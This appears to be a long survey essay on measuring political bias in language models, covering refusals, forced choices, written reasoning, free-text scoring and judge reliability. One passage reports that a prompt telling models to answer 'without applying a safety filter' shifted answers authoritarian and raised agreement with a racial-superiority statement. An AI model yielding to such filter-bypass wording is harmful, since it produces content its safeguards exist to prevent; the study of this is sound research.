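|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 0.7% (*Poli-Bias*) |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 10% (*Reducing Political Manipulation*) |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 0% (*Poli-Bias*) |
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 1% (*Reducing Political Manipulation*) |

The topics differ, and Timoneda's broad definition of refusal explains some of the gap, but probably not all. These models seem to avoid stating a political view much more often than they avoid discussing politics.

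The wording of a question matters too. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 issues, and a judge model classified the answers as taking a side in nearly every case. But some of the questions named two sides in brackets, such as "[Russia, Ukraine]", which pushes a model to choose one. Others, such as whether women should have the same rights as men, are hardly contested in most countries where these models are popular. Context can also reverse the result. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of Barmettler's ballots when given a short German summary, and 13% when given the full official text.

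Refusals can also depend on the user. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position on abortion in 35% of its responses to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its responses to everyone else, so an average that excludes refusals would mostly describe how it talks to strong conservatives. On a scale from 0 (abortion should always be illegal) to 10 (it should always be legal), DeepSeek's model averaged about 0.1 for strong conservatives and as high as 8.2 for other users when refusals were excluded. If refusals count as 5, it looks moderate with everyone.

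### Does forcing reveal a hidden preference?

Researchers who force a choice often assume that the model has a leaning which it normally conceals. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. The model favours one side, whether or not it says so.
2. Its training taught it to withhold that leaning without removing it.
3. An instruction to choose stops the withholding and leaves the leaning unchanged.

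If all three hold, forced answers show what free answers hide.

The best evidence for the second premise comes from *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), which compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier work had used tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the tuned model's internal activations that separates Republican from Democratic text. Tam gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences and measured where each sentence fell along that direction. The scores spanned 1.75 units in the base model and 0.40 in the tuned model. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with an attack on the policy, while the tuned model described it neutrally. But the partisan direction was still there after tuning, and researchers could use it to push the model's text towards one party.

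This gives much less support to the first premise. The base model attacked Medicare for All but called abortion access a right, which shows an ability to write for either party rather than a preference for one. The tuned model's text was balanced, although its scores were slightly on the Republican side. Tam suggests that the left-wing lean in forced tests may come from default choices that happen to match the options those tests call progressive. This is a plausible reading of other people's results, but Tam could not test it because none of the 84 prompts forced a choice.

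The evidence on the third premise is mixed, and the two most direct tests concern social bias and general values, not party politics. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added options such as "prefer not to answer" to tests of social bias. The results rarely changed by more than 5 percentage points, and when models did choose, their choices were similar to those they made when forced to, which is what the hidden-preference argument predicts.

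In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values, such as privacy and truthfulness, and compared the resulting rankings with the models' forced decisions in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to pick a value each time. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "equal" or "depends" and the researchers dropped those answers. So the forced value choices had mixed real priorities with nearly arbitrary picks. The higher correlation is also evidence for forced choice, because it means that the forced decisions in the dilemmas carried information about the preferences the model states when it is free not to choose.

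Forcing a choice therefore probably reveals the model's preference on questions where it has a steady one, and produces an arbitrary answer where it doesn't. The forced answers alone don't show which case applies, but repeating the questionnaire with reworded statements and reordered options would help, since an arbitrary answer is more likely to change.

Röttger and colleagues object to the argument more fundamentally. They say that if a model takes a side only when forced, that side doesn't justify conclusions about the model, because the researcher has produced a behaviour that is absent by default. One reply is that users and applications force choices too. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) gave Gemini a table of German voters' views on three issues and told it to advise each voter on a party. A voting adviser built this way needs an answer for every row, so an auditor should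 measure its forced choices.

Pressure in conversation may have a similar effect. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios with rising pressure to take a stand. Judge models rated commitment to a stance at 3.08 out of 5 for direct questions and 4.47 on average during the role-play. Political scores shifted by an average of only 0.6 points on a 200-point scale between the first and last stages, which is consistent with pressure bringing out a leaning without changing it. The size of the leaning is less certain, because the judges scored a deliberately balanced reply 15.5 points to the left, and most of the models scored between 25 and 39.

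The reply succeeds, but it justifies forced tests only as measurements of what a model does when someone forces it to choose. The test should therefore force the model in a way that resembles actual use, and few people give a chatbot a 62-item questionnaire. Some developers also instruct their models to resist forced formats. Khetan and Khetan quote a system prompt for Grok under which the model "may ignore those user-imposed restrictions" on subjective political questions. A forced score for a model with that instruction partly measures how well it follows the instruction.

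### Scoring silence and leaning separately

Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, avoid choosing between the rules by estimating separately how readily a model declines to answer and which way it leans when it does answer. They wrote 105 statements on American economic and social issues and asked six models to say in free text how far they agreed. The models were the standard ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B, plus four versions of these that they had trained to be liberal or conservative. A judge model sorted each reply into one of four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

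Their method comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to score tests whose questions differ in difficulty. In its standard form, the model for the first stage gives the probability that a language model declines statement $i$ as

$$P_i(\text{decline}) = \frac{e^{\alpha_i(\theta - \beta_i)}}{1 + e^{\alpha_i(\theta - \beta_i)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the language model's general tendency to decline, and $\beta_i$ is the value of $\theta$ at which the model is equally likely to decline or answer statement $i$. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how sharply the statement separates models that decline from models that don't. If $\theta$ is one unit above $\beta_i$, the probability of declining is 88% for a statement with a weight of 2, but only 62% for one with a weight of 0.5. The second stage places the model on a left–right scale using only the replies that took a position, with a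 separate set of weights. It also lets the distance between "agree" and "strongly agree" vary from statement to statement.

Standard ChatGPT declined 92.55% of the time and standard Llama 55.02%. The liberal and conservative versions of ChatGPT declined less than 2% of the time, so partisan training nearly eliminated its refusals. In the second stage, both standard models fell between their liberal and conservative versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that standard models, and ChatGPT in particular, are far less biased than earlier studies claimed.

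The refusal rates show that a forced test would have misdescribed ChatGPT's usual behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that it has no lean. Each model responded to each statement 105 times, and ChatGPT's position was calculated from roughly 820 of its about 11,000 replies, all from statements it happened to answer. ChatGPT could also lean moderately in either direction and still fall between two deliberately partisan models.

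Timoneda fills in the missing answers with extreme values to show how much they could change the result. In the abortion conversations, Claude's answers moved towards the user's side by 0.30 points for each step on a five-step scale of user identity, based on 65 answers. Depending on what the refused answers would have been, the true figure could be anywhere from -2.55 to +2.59. For GPT-5.5, which almost always answered, the range is 0.32 to 1.08, so it moves towards the user whatever its few missing answers would have been.

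## Reasoning in writing before the answer

Unlike a forced choice, the chain-of-thought format lets a model write an explanation before it answers. The model then computes its option probabilities from text that includes the explanation, so writing it can change the answer.

### How the text changes the option

Let $q$ be a question, $r$ one of the many texts a model might write in response, and $a$ one of the options. The probability that a run ends in option $a$ is

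$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, r)$$

When a model writes out reasoning $r$ before answering, the probability that it chooses an option is the probability of each possible $r$ times the probability of the option given that $r$, summed over all $r$. Direct classification uses the option probabilities without any $r$, so the two results need not be equal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that direct classification of an economic statement gives 25% to the strongly left-wing option, 35% to the mildly left-wing, 25% to the mildly right-wing and 15% to the strongly right-wing. If the options are 0.37 points apart, as on an average economic item of the PCT, the statement adds -0.074 points to the coordinate. If the model then reasons in writing before it answers, and argues for each option as often as those percentages, the average over many runs is still -0.074. If it always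 argues for its most likely option, the statement adds -0.185. Over 18 such statements, the totals are -1.3 and -3.3, so the model scores two points further left even though its most likely option hasn't changed on any statement.

Text written before the answer can commit the model to a side. In an example from Debevc and colleagues, a model responds to a Political Compass Test statement on globalisation by writing that it agrees, because multinational corporations have often gained at the expense of local communities. Choosing "disagree" after that would contradict what it wrote. The researchers compared the stance at the end of such replies with the option the model then chose, and the two matched in 95.0% of the clear cases. The smallest models contradicted themselves fairly often, with match rates of 75.3% for Gemma 3 1B and 88.0% for Gemma 3 4B. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment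 in LLMs* (2026), models argued in the role of individual voters, and their arguments also generally implied their final answers.

The written reasoning can also add qualifications. A model that lists exceptions to a statement may then choose "agree" instead of "strongly agree", which moves its score towards the centre. Debevc and colleagues found phrases typical of qualified language in 28.6% of the explanations, although their automatic count could not distinguish hedging from ordinary careful prose.

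Sometimes the model reinterprets the statement. When told to answer as an authoritarian left-winger, Gemma 3 27B rejected "an eye for an eye" and argued for rehabilitation and attention to the social causes of crime. It turned a statement about punishment into one about inequality, and its answer counted as libertarian.

A model may also have in effect chosen its answer before it writes an explanation. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured such first guesses by closing a model's reasoning block while it was still empty and sampling 64 immediate answers to each question. On a set of logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1's most common immediate answer was right 29.4% of the time, compared with 54.0% after reasoning, so the reasoning did more than justify the guess. The guess still had an effect, as the three models tested wrote 21% to 42% more on puzzles where their guess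 was further from the final answer. Models may justify their first guesses more often when responding to political statements, because there is no right answer for the reasoning to reach instead, but the paper did not test political questions.

### Prompted reasoning, built-in reasoning and written answers

Researchers use at least three procedures in which a model writes before it chooses, and their results are not interchangeable.

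Prompted chain-of-thought needs only an instruction, such as "Let's think step by step", and works with any model that follows instructions. In *Think Again!*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) told models to put their reasoning between one pair of markers and their chosen option between another. In another condition, they showed each model its own reasoning and answer and asked it to reconsider.

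Developers build in a reasoning mode by training the model to write out its working, often at length, before it replies to the user. Some models, including Qwen 3, let the user switch this mode on and off. DeepSeek R1 does not, and Exler and colleagues could not limit it to a one-word answer on the Wahl-O-Mat, so they had the models mark their final answers and extracted those. The amount of reasoning also varies widely. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five models with reasoning on and found averages ranging from 33 tokens per question for Claude, about a sentence or two, to 2,639 for Qwen3.5, which is several pages.

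Debevc and colleagues used the third procedure, in which the model answers in prose and then picks the matching option. The prose answer need not contain any reasoning, since "I agree with this" would be enough. Their prompts asked for a short answer, a neutral one or explicit reasoning. With Qwen 3, they combined this procedure with its built-in reasoning mode, so the model could reason, write its answer and then choose.

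### The chat experiment with Gemma 3 and Qwen 3

Each of the eight models answered the PCT in English in six conditions, its default and five political personas, with 300 prompt configurations per condition. The configurations differed in features such as the instruction's wording, the order of the options and the cue for the final choice. The four Qwen 3 models completed the full set twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off, while the four Gemma 3 models ran only in standard chat.

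Negative numbers in the table mean a shift to the left on the economic axis or towards the libertarian end of the social axis.

| Comparison | Economic shift | Social shift | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 chat, reasoning on against off | -0.33 (95% interval -0.56 to -0.18) | -0.20 (interval includes zero) | Many matched prompts, personas included |
| Chat with reasoning against direct classification | -1.91 | -1.54 | 12 matched prompts per model |
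| Standard chat against direct classification | -0.65 (interval includes zero) | -0.72 (interval includes zero) | 12 matched prompts per model |

Switching on Qwen 3's reasoning mode moved the economic score left by a third of a point, slightly less than the effect of changing the answer to one average economic item by one step. The shift is consistent enough to be real, though the interval is based on only four models. The social score showed no clear change on average, because Qwen 3 8B moved towards the authoritarian end while the other three moved the other way.

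The -0.33 is an average over default and persona answers, so it doesn't show that Qwen 3's default lean grew by that much. A uniform shift to the left makes a Marxist persona more extreme and a free-market persona less extreme.

The clearest effect of the reasoning mode was to reduce the spread of scores across prompts. Debevc and colleagues drew an ellipse around the scores for each model in each condition, and in all 24 cases the ellipse was smaller with reasoning on. The median area fell to 0.51 of its size without reasoning. Most of the reduction was on the social axis, where the median standard deviation fell to 0.56 of its value without reasoning. On the economic axis it fell only to 0.85, and in 8 of the 24 cases it didn't fall at all. Two differently worded prompts would therefore usually produce more similar social scores with reasoning on, but not reliably more similar economic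 scores.

The gaps between chat and direct classification are larger but much less certain. The two experiments sampled their prompts separately, so only 12 configurations per model matched exactly. The standard-chat gaps look reliable if each pair of prompts is treated as independent evidence, but not once the analysis accounts for many pairs coming from the same few models. The gaps with reasoning are better supported and remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

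In the direct comparison within Qwen 3, reasoning moves the economic score by 0.33 points. This comparison uses far more data than subtracting one row of the table from another, which gives 1.26 points (1.91 minus 0.65). The rows cover different sets of runs, and the standard-chat row includes Gemma models that have no counterpart with reasoning, so the subtraction mixes the effect of reasoning with differences between models.

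Differences in sampling settings make all three rows harder to interpret. Debevc and colleagues used the developers' recommended settings. For Qwen 3, these were a temperature of 0.6 and up to 8,192 tokens with reasoning on, and a temperature of 0.7 and up to 4,096 tokens with reasoning off. The software also drew from a wider range of probable tokens with reasoning on. The lower temperature would reduce the spread of scores and the wider range would increase it, so the settings might have strengthened or weakened the steadying effect. Debevc and colleagues therefore attribute the results to the complete procedures and not to reasoning alone.

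Direct classification uses a model's raw probabilities without sampling, which corresponds to a temperature of 1. When a model writes text at a temperature of 0.6 or 0.7, it favours its more likely positions more heavily than those probabilities do. As in the invented example above, this could push scores further from the centre even if reasoning had no effect, and it may explain part of the gap between Qwen 3's chat scores and its direct scores.

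One sentence in the prompt could shift the chat scores more than switching reasoning on or off did. Some configurations included an instruction to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". After adjustment for the other factors, social scores under this instruction were 0.59 to 3.12 points more authoritarian in all 12 combinations of model and mode, so reasoning did not prevent the shift. In default chat, agreement with the PCT's statement on racial superiority rose by an average of 1.32 steps on a scale that spans three steps. The model writes its answer in response to the whole prompt, so a leading instruction can affect the score.

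### What counts as a direct answer

Researchers estimate the effect of reasoning by comparing a model's answers with and without it, but a model asked for a direct answer may still reason in writing first. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) distinguish requested direct answers from forced ones. For a requested answer, the researcher asks for the answer alone but doesn't restrict what the model writes. For a forced answer, the researcher adds an answer prefix and stops the model after at most 16 more tokens, which leaves almost no room for reasoning. Of the 20 published comparisons they reviewed, 16 used requested answers.

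Many models reason in writing before they answer, even when told not to. Ariel and colleagues told 29 open-weight models not to show any working under any circumstances, but about a third of the replies to maths questions still ran past 16 tokens. Length alone doesn't prove reasoning, so they used a judge model to check a sample of answers from the main experiment. It found a genuine reasoning step in 44% to 68% of the long answers, depending on the test, and in at most 1% of the short ones.

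The measured effect of reasoning is smaller when the direct answers used for comparison already contain reasoning. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, answered 398 competition maths questions with its reasoning mode off. Its accuracy with chain-of-thought was 2.7 percentage points higher than when it was asked to answer directly, and 16.0 points higher than when it was forced to. Across the 29 models, switching between requested and forced direct answers changed which model gained more from chain-of-thought in about one in five pairs.

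None of these questions was political, and a political questionnaire offers fixed options, which make short answers easier. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of fixed options in *Thinking Inertia*. They switched off or minimised the reasoning mode of six models and counted replies with a visible reasoning step.

| Type of question | Reasoning mode off or minimal | Also told to answer without reasoning |
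|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 46% | 5% |
| Open answer | nearly 100% | 62% |

The PCT belongs in the middle row, so a strict instruction should remove most of the problem, but switching off the reasoning mode may not. Models also differ widely in how often they reason visibly with the mode off. Qwen3-32B did so in 4.1% of its replies to multiple-choice humanities questions, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 82.7%. Those questions are probably the closest match to political statements in this test. Ranking the two models by how much reasoning changes their political scores could therefore reflect little more than this difference.

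Debevc and colleagues avoid this problem in their direct scores by reading the option probabilities before the model has written anything. Their comparison within Qwen 3 still has the problem, because the model wrote an answer even with the reasoning mode off, and some of the prompts explicitly asked for reasoning. The -0.33 is therefore the effect of more reasoning compared with less, and probably understates the effect of reasoning compared with none.

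In *Think Again!*, Kour and colleagues requested direct answers, but their prompts also included two worked examples of the answer format. When Ariel and colleagues put five examples with bare answers in the prompt, the share of long replies to school maths questions fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. If the examples in *Think Again!* were similar, few of the answers it counted as direct contained written reasoning.

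Forcing a model to answer directly does not necessarily produce a truer answer. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) made twelve models choose between investments with a single token, and they liken such choices to people's fast, intuitive judgements. The models consistently preferred less risk, but moving an option to another place in the list could change how much a model valued it. Ariel and colleagues acknowledge that starting a reply and cutting it short can also change how some models answer. They recommend choosing the kind of direct answer that matches how people will use the model, and reporting how many replies were long.

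Three leading developers no longer let users switch off reasoning in their flagship models, so researchers may soon have little choice about whether a model reasons before it answers. With those models, a researcher can ask for an immediate answer or, where the software allows it, write the start of the reply. A "direct" score for a 2026 flagship and one for GPT-3.5 may therefore come from quite different procedures, even if the question and options are identical.

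### Whether reasoning moderates political answers

Reasoning does not reliably make models more moderate. Kour and colleagues ran the broadest test, with 10 models and 20 topics, from abortion and immigration to sport and lifestyle. Every question had a neutral option and a "refused" option, and each model answered it five times per condition. They scored strength of opinion from 0 to 1 as the average distance from neutral, counting refusals as neutral.

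With reasoning, the strength score rose in six models and fell in four. GPT-4o went from 0.45 to 0.64 and Qwen 2.5 72B from 0.36 to 0.54, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.79 to 0.69. The average over all ten rose only from 0.53 to 0.56. The five models with the mildest direct answers all gave stronger answers with reasoning, and the three with the strongest all gave milder ones. Chance would produce some convergence, though probably not this much in averages over hundreds of questions. Perhaps the considerations a model writes out support taking a side when it would otherwise have answered "neutral", and support a milder answer when it would otherwise have answered "strongly agree".

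This test measures strength rather than direction, and it includes topics with no political content. On the political topics, most models leaned towards progressive and collectivist positions, and newer versions leaned further that way than older ones under all three kinds of prompt. Llama 3.3 70B itself wrote the questions, and no experts checked them for balance, so the comparison between conditions is more reliable than the measured leanings.

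Asking the models to reconsider made little difference to most answers. The share that moved by more than half the length of the scale ranged from almost none for GPT-4o to 8% for Llama 3.2 3B. The models often justified these reversals by saying that they should respond as an AI and not as a person, which reinterprets the question and is not a change of political view.

Kour and colleagues also found that reasoning made answers less repeatable. Agreement between runs of the same question fell in nine of the ten models, by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The smaller spread that Debevc and colleagues found with Qwen 3 seems to contradict this, but the two studies measured different things. Kour and colleagues repeated one prompt and compared reasoning with answering with only an option, so the reasoning condition added a long random text that could lead to different answers on different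 runs. Debevc and colleagues varied the prompt and compared two conditions that both included written text. They also used totals over 62 statements, where changes on single statements can cancel out. Reasoning can plausibly make a model's overall score less sensitive to the prompt while making its answer to any one question less predictable.

Other comparisons between modes show small average effects. GPT-5 had 30% less political bias than earlier models in both instant and thinking modes, according to OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), as covered in Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). In the comparison of moral judgements, agreement among the five models was 0.78 in one mode and 0.79 in the other, where 1 is perfect agreement. On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed most, agreement rose from 0.08 to 0.23 with reasoning,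 which resembles the convergence in *Think Again!* but could be chance. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), where models predicted the answers of individual survey respondents, reasoning changed accuracy by no more than 2 percentage points.

Reasoning does not correct biased judgement in general either. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested models for six cognitive biases, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number. Reasoning models were no less biased than versions without reasoning, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the biases.

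The best evidence that reasoning can amplify a preference concerns social groups. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* contrasts questions about one person, such as whether a school should hire Mary, with questions that make the model choose between Mary and James. Reasoning had little effect on questions about one person, but when the models had to choose between two people, it strengthened their preferences and made them more stable when the researchers reworded the prompt. If the same holds for political questions, reasoning would matter less on the PCT, which presents one statement at a time, than in a test where the model chooses between two parties or two sides of a conflict. No political experiment has yet compared the two kinds of question with reasoning on and off.

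Reasoning may also make a model's answers differ more between the political roles it is asked to play. In *Language, Culture, and Ideology* (2025), models judged whether political tweets were offensive from the viewpoint of different ideologies. DeepSeek-V3, which did not use reasoning in that test, gave nearly the same judgements when playing a far-right reader as when playing a progressive one, while the reasoning models separated the two more clearly. The models may differ in other ways too, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of the same model with and without reasoning.

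A reasoning model may not reason on some topics. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 often answered sensitive questions about Chinese history and politics with ready-made nationalistic replies instead of its usual reasoning. These replies gave it the highest bias score of the six models tested. An average over many topics would mix such replies with reasoned answers, so researchers studying how reasoning affects a score need to check that each answer contains reasoning.

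## Open-ended answers and how they are scored

When a model answers a questionnaire, researchers score only the option it picks, not any reasoning that comes before it. In open-ended generation, the whole text is the answer, so they must choose which features to score. Most researchers measure stance, slant or even-handedness, and a model can look neutral on one of these and biased on another.

### What free text makes measurable

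Stance is the position a text takes on a statement, usually recorded as "agree", "disagree" or "neither". It is the closest equivalent to a chosen option. Slant is the way a text favours one side through its wording and selection of facts, whatever position it takes. Suppose a user asks for a short article on whether the rich are too highly taxed, and a model writes this (invented) reply:

> Economists disagree about whether the rich are too highly taxed. Critics say that the system punishes job creators and that the death tax breaks up family firms. Others believe the government needs the revenue.

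The stance is "neither", because the text reports a disagreement without settling it. But the critics get two concrete arguments and their opponents get one vague one. The vocabulary also favors the critics. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) cites a 2010 study in which right-leaning American news outlets tended to write "death tax" and left-leaning ones "estate tax". Republicans in Congress use "job creators" much more than Democrats do. If the text instead used "estate tax", left out "job creators" and added that investors often pay a lower rate than wage earners, its stance would still be "neither", but it would slant the other way.

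Even-handedness is how equally a model treats opposing requests, so measuring it takes at least two texts. If a user asks for an essay arguing that the rich pay too much tax, the essay's stance shows only that the model followed the instruction. A researcher can also ask for the opposite essay and compare the two. If the model writes three well-supported paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, it has treated the two sides unevenly, even though each text takes the requested position.

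### From a prompt to a score

The researcher first writes a prompt that either asks for the model's opinion or sets an ordinary writing task in which an opinion may appear. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) took 100 templates from a collection of realistic user requests, such as for a letter to one's boss or the plot of a novel. They combined these with 60 political issues, three framings of each issue and two languages, which made 36,000 prompts per model.

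The model then writes a response to each prompt. The researcher chooses the temperature and whether to include a system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation.

Human coders can't label 36,000 texts per model, so they usually label a sample. Researchers use that sample to choose or check a judge model, which labels the rest. Lim and Röttger used five labels, from "only pro" to "only con", and a sixth for refusals. On their scale, a text that says capitalism is good but has risks counts as "mostly pro".

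The last step is to turn the labels into a score. In Lim and Röttger's study, between 43% and 67% of replies were neutral, depending on the model, the language and the country the issue concerned. They reported the whole distribution, so they didn't have to drop or recode the neutral replies.

### Scoring stance

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, measured stance with 89 statements from the PCT and the political items of the World Values Survey. They preferred the survey because its makers document how they develop and test their questions. GPT-4 wrote two more versions of each statement, one reworded and one reversed to express the opposite political view. The researchers combined the three versions with ten ways of asking, nine of which invited free text and one of which asked for a rating from 1 to 5. Eleven models answered the 30 prompts for each statement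 three times, which gave 88,110 responses.

A classifier labelled each response as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated, and the researchers discarded the unrelated ones. They count a model as biased if it consistently takes one side. Their score can be written as

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{(A_R - D_R) - (A_L - D_L)}{2}$$

where $A_R$ and $D_R$ are the shares of responses that agree and disagree with right-wing statements, and $A_L$ and $D_L$ are the same for left-wing statements. The score runs from -1 (left) to +1 (right). Suppose a model agrees with left-wing statements 60% of the time and disagrees 20% of the time, and agrees with right-wing ones 30% of the time and disagrees 50% of the time. Its score is (-0.2 - 0.4) / 2 = -0.3.

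A model that agreed with everything would score zero, which removes a weakness of the PCT's social axis. Faulborn and colleagues intend this result because they define ideology as a stable, connected set of ideas, which a model that argues for both sides doesn't have. But the score combines how often a model takes a side with which side it takes. A model that stayed neutral in 70% of its responses and took the left-wing side in the rest would also score -0.3.

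None of the eleven models was clearly right-wing. Instruction-tuned models were further left than their base versions in all three families where the researchers could compare them. GPT-4 was close to the centre. GPT-3.5 leaned clearly left, more so on the PCT than on the World Values Survey. The wording of individual statements explains some of this. GPT-3.5 agreed with a PCT statement that people who refuse to work should not expect society's support, and with a survey statement that the government should do more to provide for everyone.

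### Scoring slant

OpenAI designed its 2025 evaluation to measure how a model communicates as well as what it supports. The company wrote about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics. Each set of five ranges from an emotionally charged liberal question through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. The neutral question on immigration asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative version begins, "Our country is being invaded, and we're losing control."

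GPT-5 in its thinking mode acts as the judge. It looks for five kinds of bias and gives each answer an overall score from 0 to 1:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes
- repeating and amplifying the user's political language
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side more than another when the user has not asked for a one-sided answer
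- declining a political question without a valid reason

This score doesn't show whether a bias leans left or right, so a model that kept volunteering conservative opinions could get the same score as one that kept volunteering liberal ones. The worst scores among OpenAI's older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity don't score zero, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than for judging how biased any one of them is.

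Charged liberal prompts produced more bias than charged conservative ones. The difference could come from the models or from the prompts, which differ in more than political slant. On the border, for example, the charged liberal question calls current policy racist, while the charged conservative question proposes using the military. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses show signs of political bias. The company attributes this partly to how rarely users ask politically slanted questions, so the figure is weak evidence about bias in political conversations.

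Rozado's report, published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, identifies the direction of bias. It combines four measurements of 20 conversational models, and also includes six base models and two models trained to lean left or right.

For the most original of the four methods, Rozado picked 1,000 two-word terms that Democrats used far more than Republicans in congressional speeches from 2010 to 2022, and 1,000 that Republicans used far more. Each model then wrote policy recommendations on 27 topics and comments on 290 public figures. Rozado calculated how far the model's use of these terms diverged from each party's and subtracted one divergence from the other. All 20 conversational models were closer to the Democrats in their use of the terms.

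For the next two measurements, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled the policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and the comments on public figures as positive, neutral or negative. The recommendations were mostly left-leaning, and the comments were more positive about left-of-centre figures. This difference in tone is hard to interpret without knowing what a fair text would say, since an accurate account of a politician convicted of a crime will sound negative. The fourth measurement averages results from three political questionnaires, including the PCT.

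Rozado checked the vocabulary measure on a million articles from 48 news outlets. Its results correlated at 0.80 with the ratings of AllSides, a company that classifies outlets by political leaning. This is good evidence that the measure orders texts correctly from left to right, but a correlation can't show where the neutral point lies. If Democratic terms such as "health insurance" are more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget", every model will look somewhat Democratic. Rozado raises this possibility because the model trained to lean right used only slightly more Republican terms than Democratic ones.

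To combine the four results, Rozado converted each into a z-score:

$$z = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{s}$$

Here $x$ is a model's result, $\bar{x}$ is the models' average result and $s$ is their standard deviation. Averaging the four z-scores gives each measurement equal weight, but it compares each model with the other models rather than with a neutral text. The combined score can therefore rank the models, but evidence that even the least biased ones lean left has to come from the separate measurements. Google made both the least biased conversational model in the ranking, Gemma 1.1 2B, and the most biased, Gemini 1.5 Flash. Rozado notes that a different mix of methods might produce a different order.

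### Comparing answers to opposing requests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of even-handedness that uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. Each pair has one prompt from each side of a topic, and both are requests for the same kind of text, such as a persuasive essay, a story, a joke or an assessment of the evidence.

In Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads both responses and chooses among three options: response A is better, response B is better, or they are similarly helpful. The criteria depend on the task. The judge compares arguments on evidence and persuasiveness, and creative writing on originality and execution. A pair counts as even-handed if the judge gives the "similar" option a probability above 0.5. Anthropic scores free text by direct classification,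 so a judge that favoured a particular letter or position would distort the result.

The judge also rates each response separately for refusal and for how far it acknowledges opposing arguments. The even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Claude, Grok and Llama had their usual system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Claude's prompt includes instructions to be politically balanced. Anthropic says system prompts can make an appreciable difference, so the lack of one may explain part of GPT-5's lower score.

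Anthropic has continued to use the test. *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report released with the model, placed it within about a percentage point of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. All three were more even-handed with extended reasoning switched on, whereas in 2025 Anthropic had found no significant improvement from reasoning. A small change to the grading software also slightly altered the scores of older models, according to the system card. Recent Claude models score so close together near the top of the scale that a difference of a point or two between them means little.

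A model could pass this test and fail the others, or the reverse. The table shows how I expect each definition of bias to apply to three invented models.

| Invented model | Faulborn and colleagues | OpenAI | Rozado | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for higher taxes on the rich whenever a user asks its opinion | Left-leaning | Biased, with no direction | Left-leaning | Even-handed if it helps both sides equally well |
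| Takes no position but writes "death tax" and "job creators" | Neutral | Biased if its coverage is one-sided | Right-leaning vocabulary | Even-handed if opposing requests get similar replies |
| Writes a strong essay for higher taxes and a weak one against them, each on request | Not tested | Not one-sided coverage, because the user asked for one side | Not tested | Not even-handed |

### How well judges match human coders

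All these scores depend on the labels being right, which is more likely when the texts state a position plainly. Röttger and colleagues had people label 200 texts, 100 each from Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. Their judge, GPT-4, matched 99% of the human labels for Mistral 7B and 100% for GPT-3.5. The task was easy, however, because the prompts told the models to take a clear stance. A judge that always answered "disagree" would have matched 79% of the human labels.

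Judges do less well on texts that resemble social media posts. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) had models reply to 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries, and also quote each post with a comment. The judge, Google's Gemma 3 27B, labelled each response as supporting, opposing, neutral or uncertain. Human reviewers found it right on 31 of 35 replies (89%) and 28 of 35 quote posts (80%). These samples are small, and the 95% intervals run from about 74% to 95% for replies and from 64% to 90% for quote posts. The reviewers could also see the judge's labels, which may have made them more likely to agree with them.

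Osman and colleagues then examined 30 cases in which a model's stance seemed to change between a multiple-choice question, a reply and a quote post. They found that the judge had given only three wrong labels, but that in 22 instances the model had expressed its stance weakly or indirectly, which can make the right label unclear.

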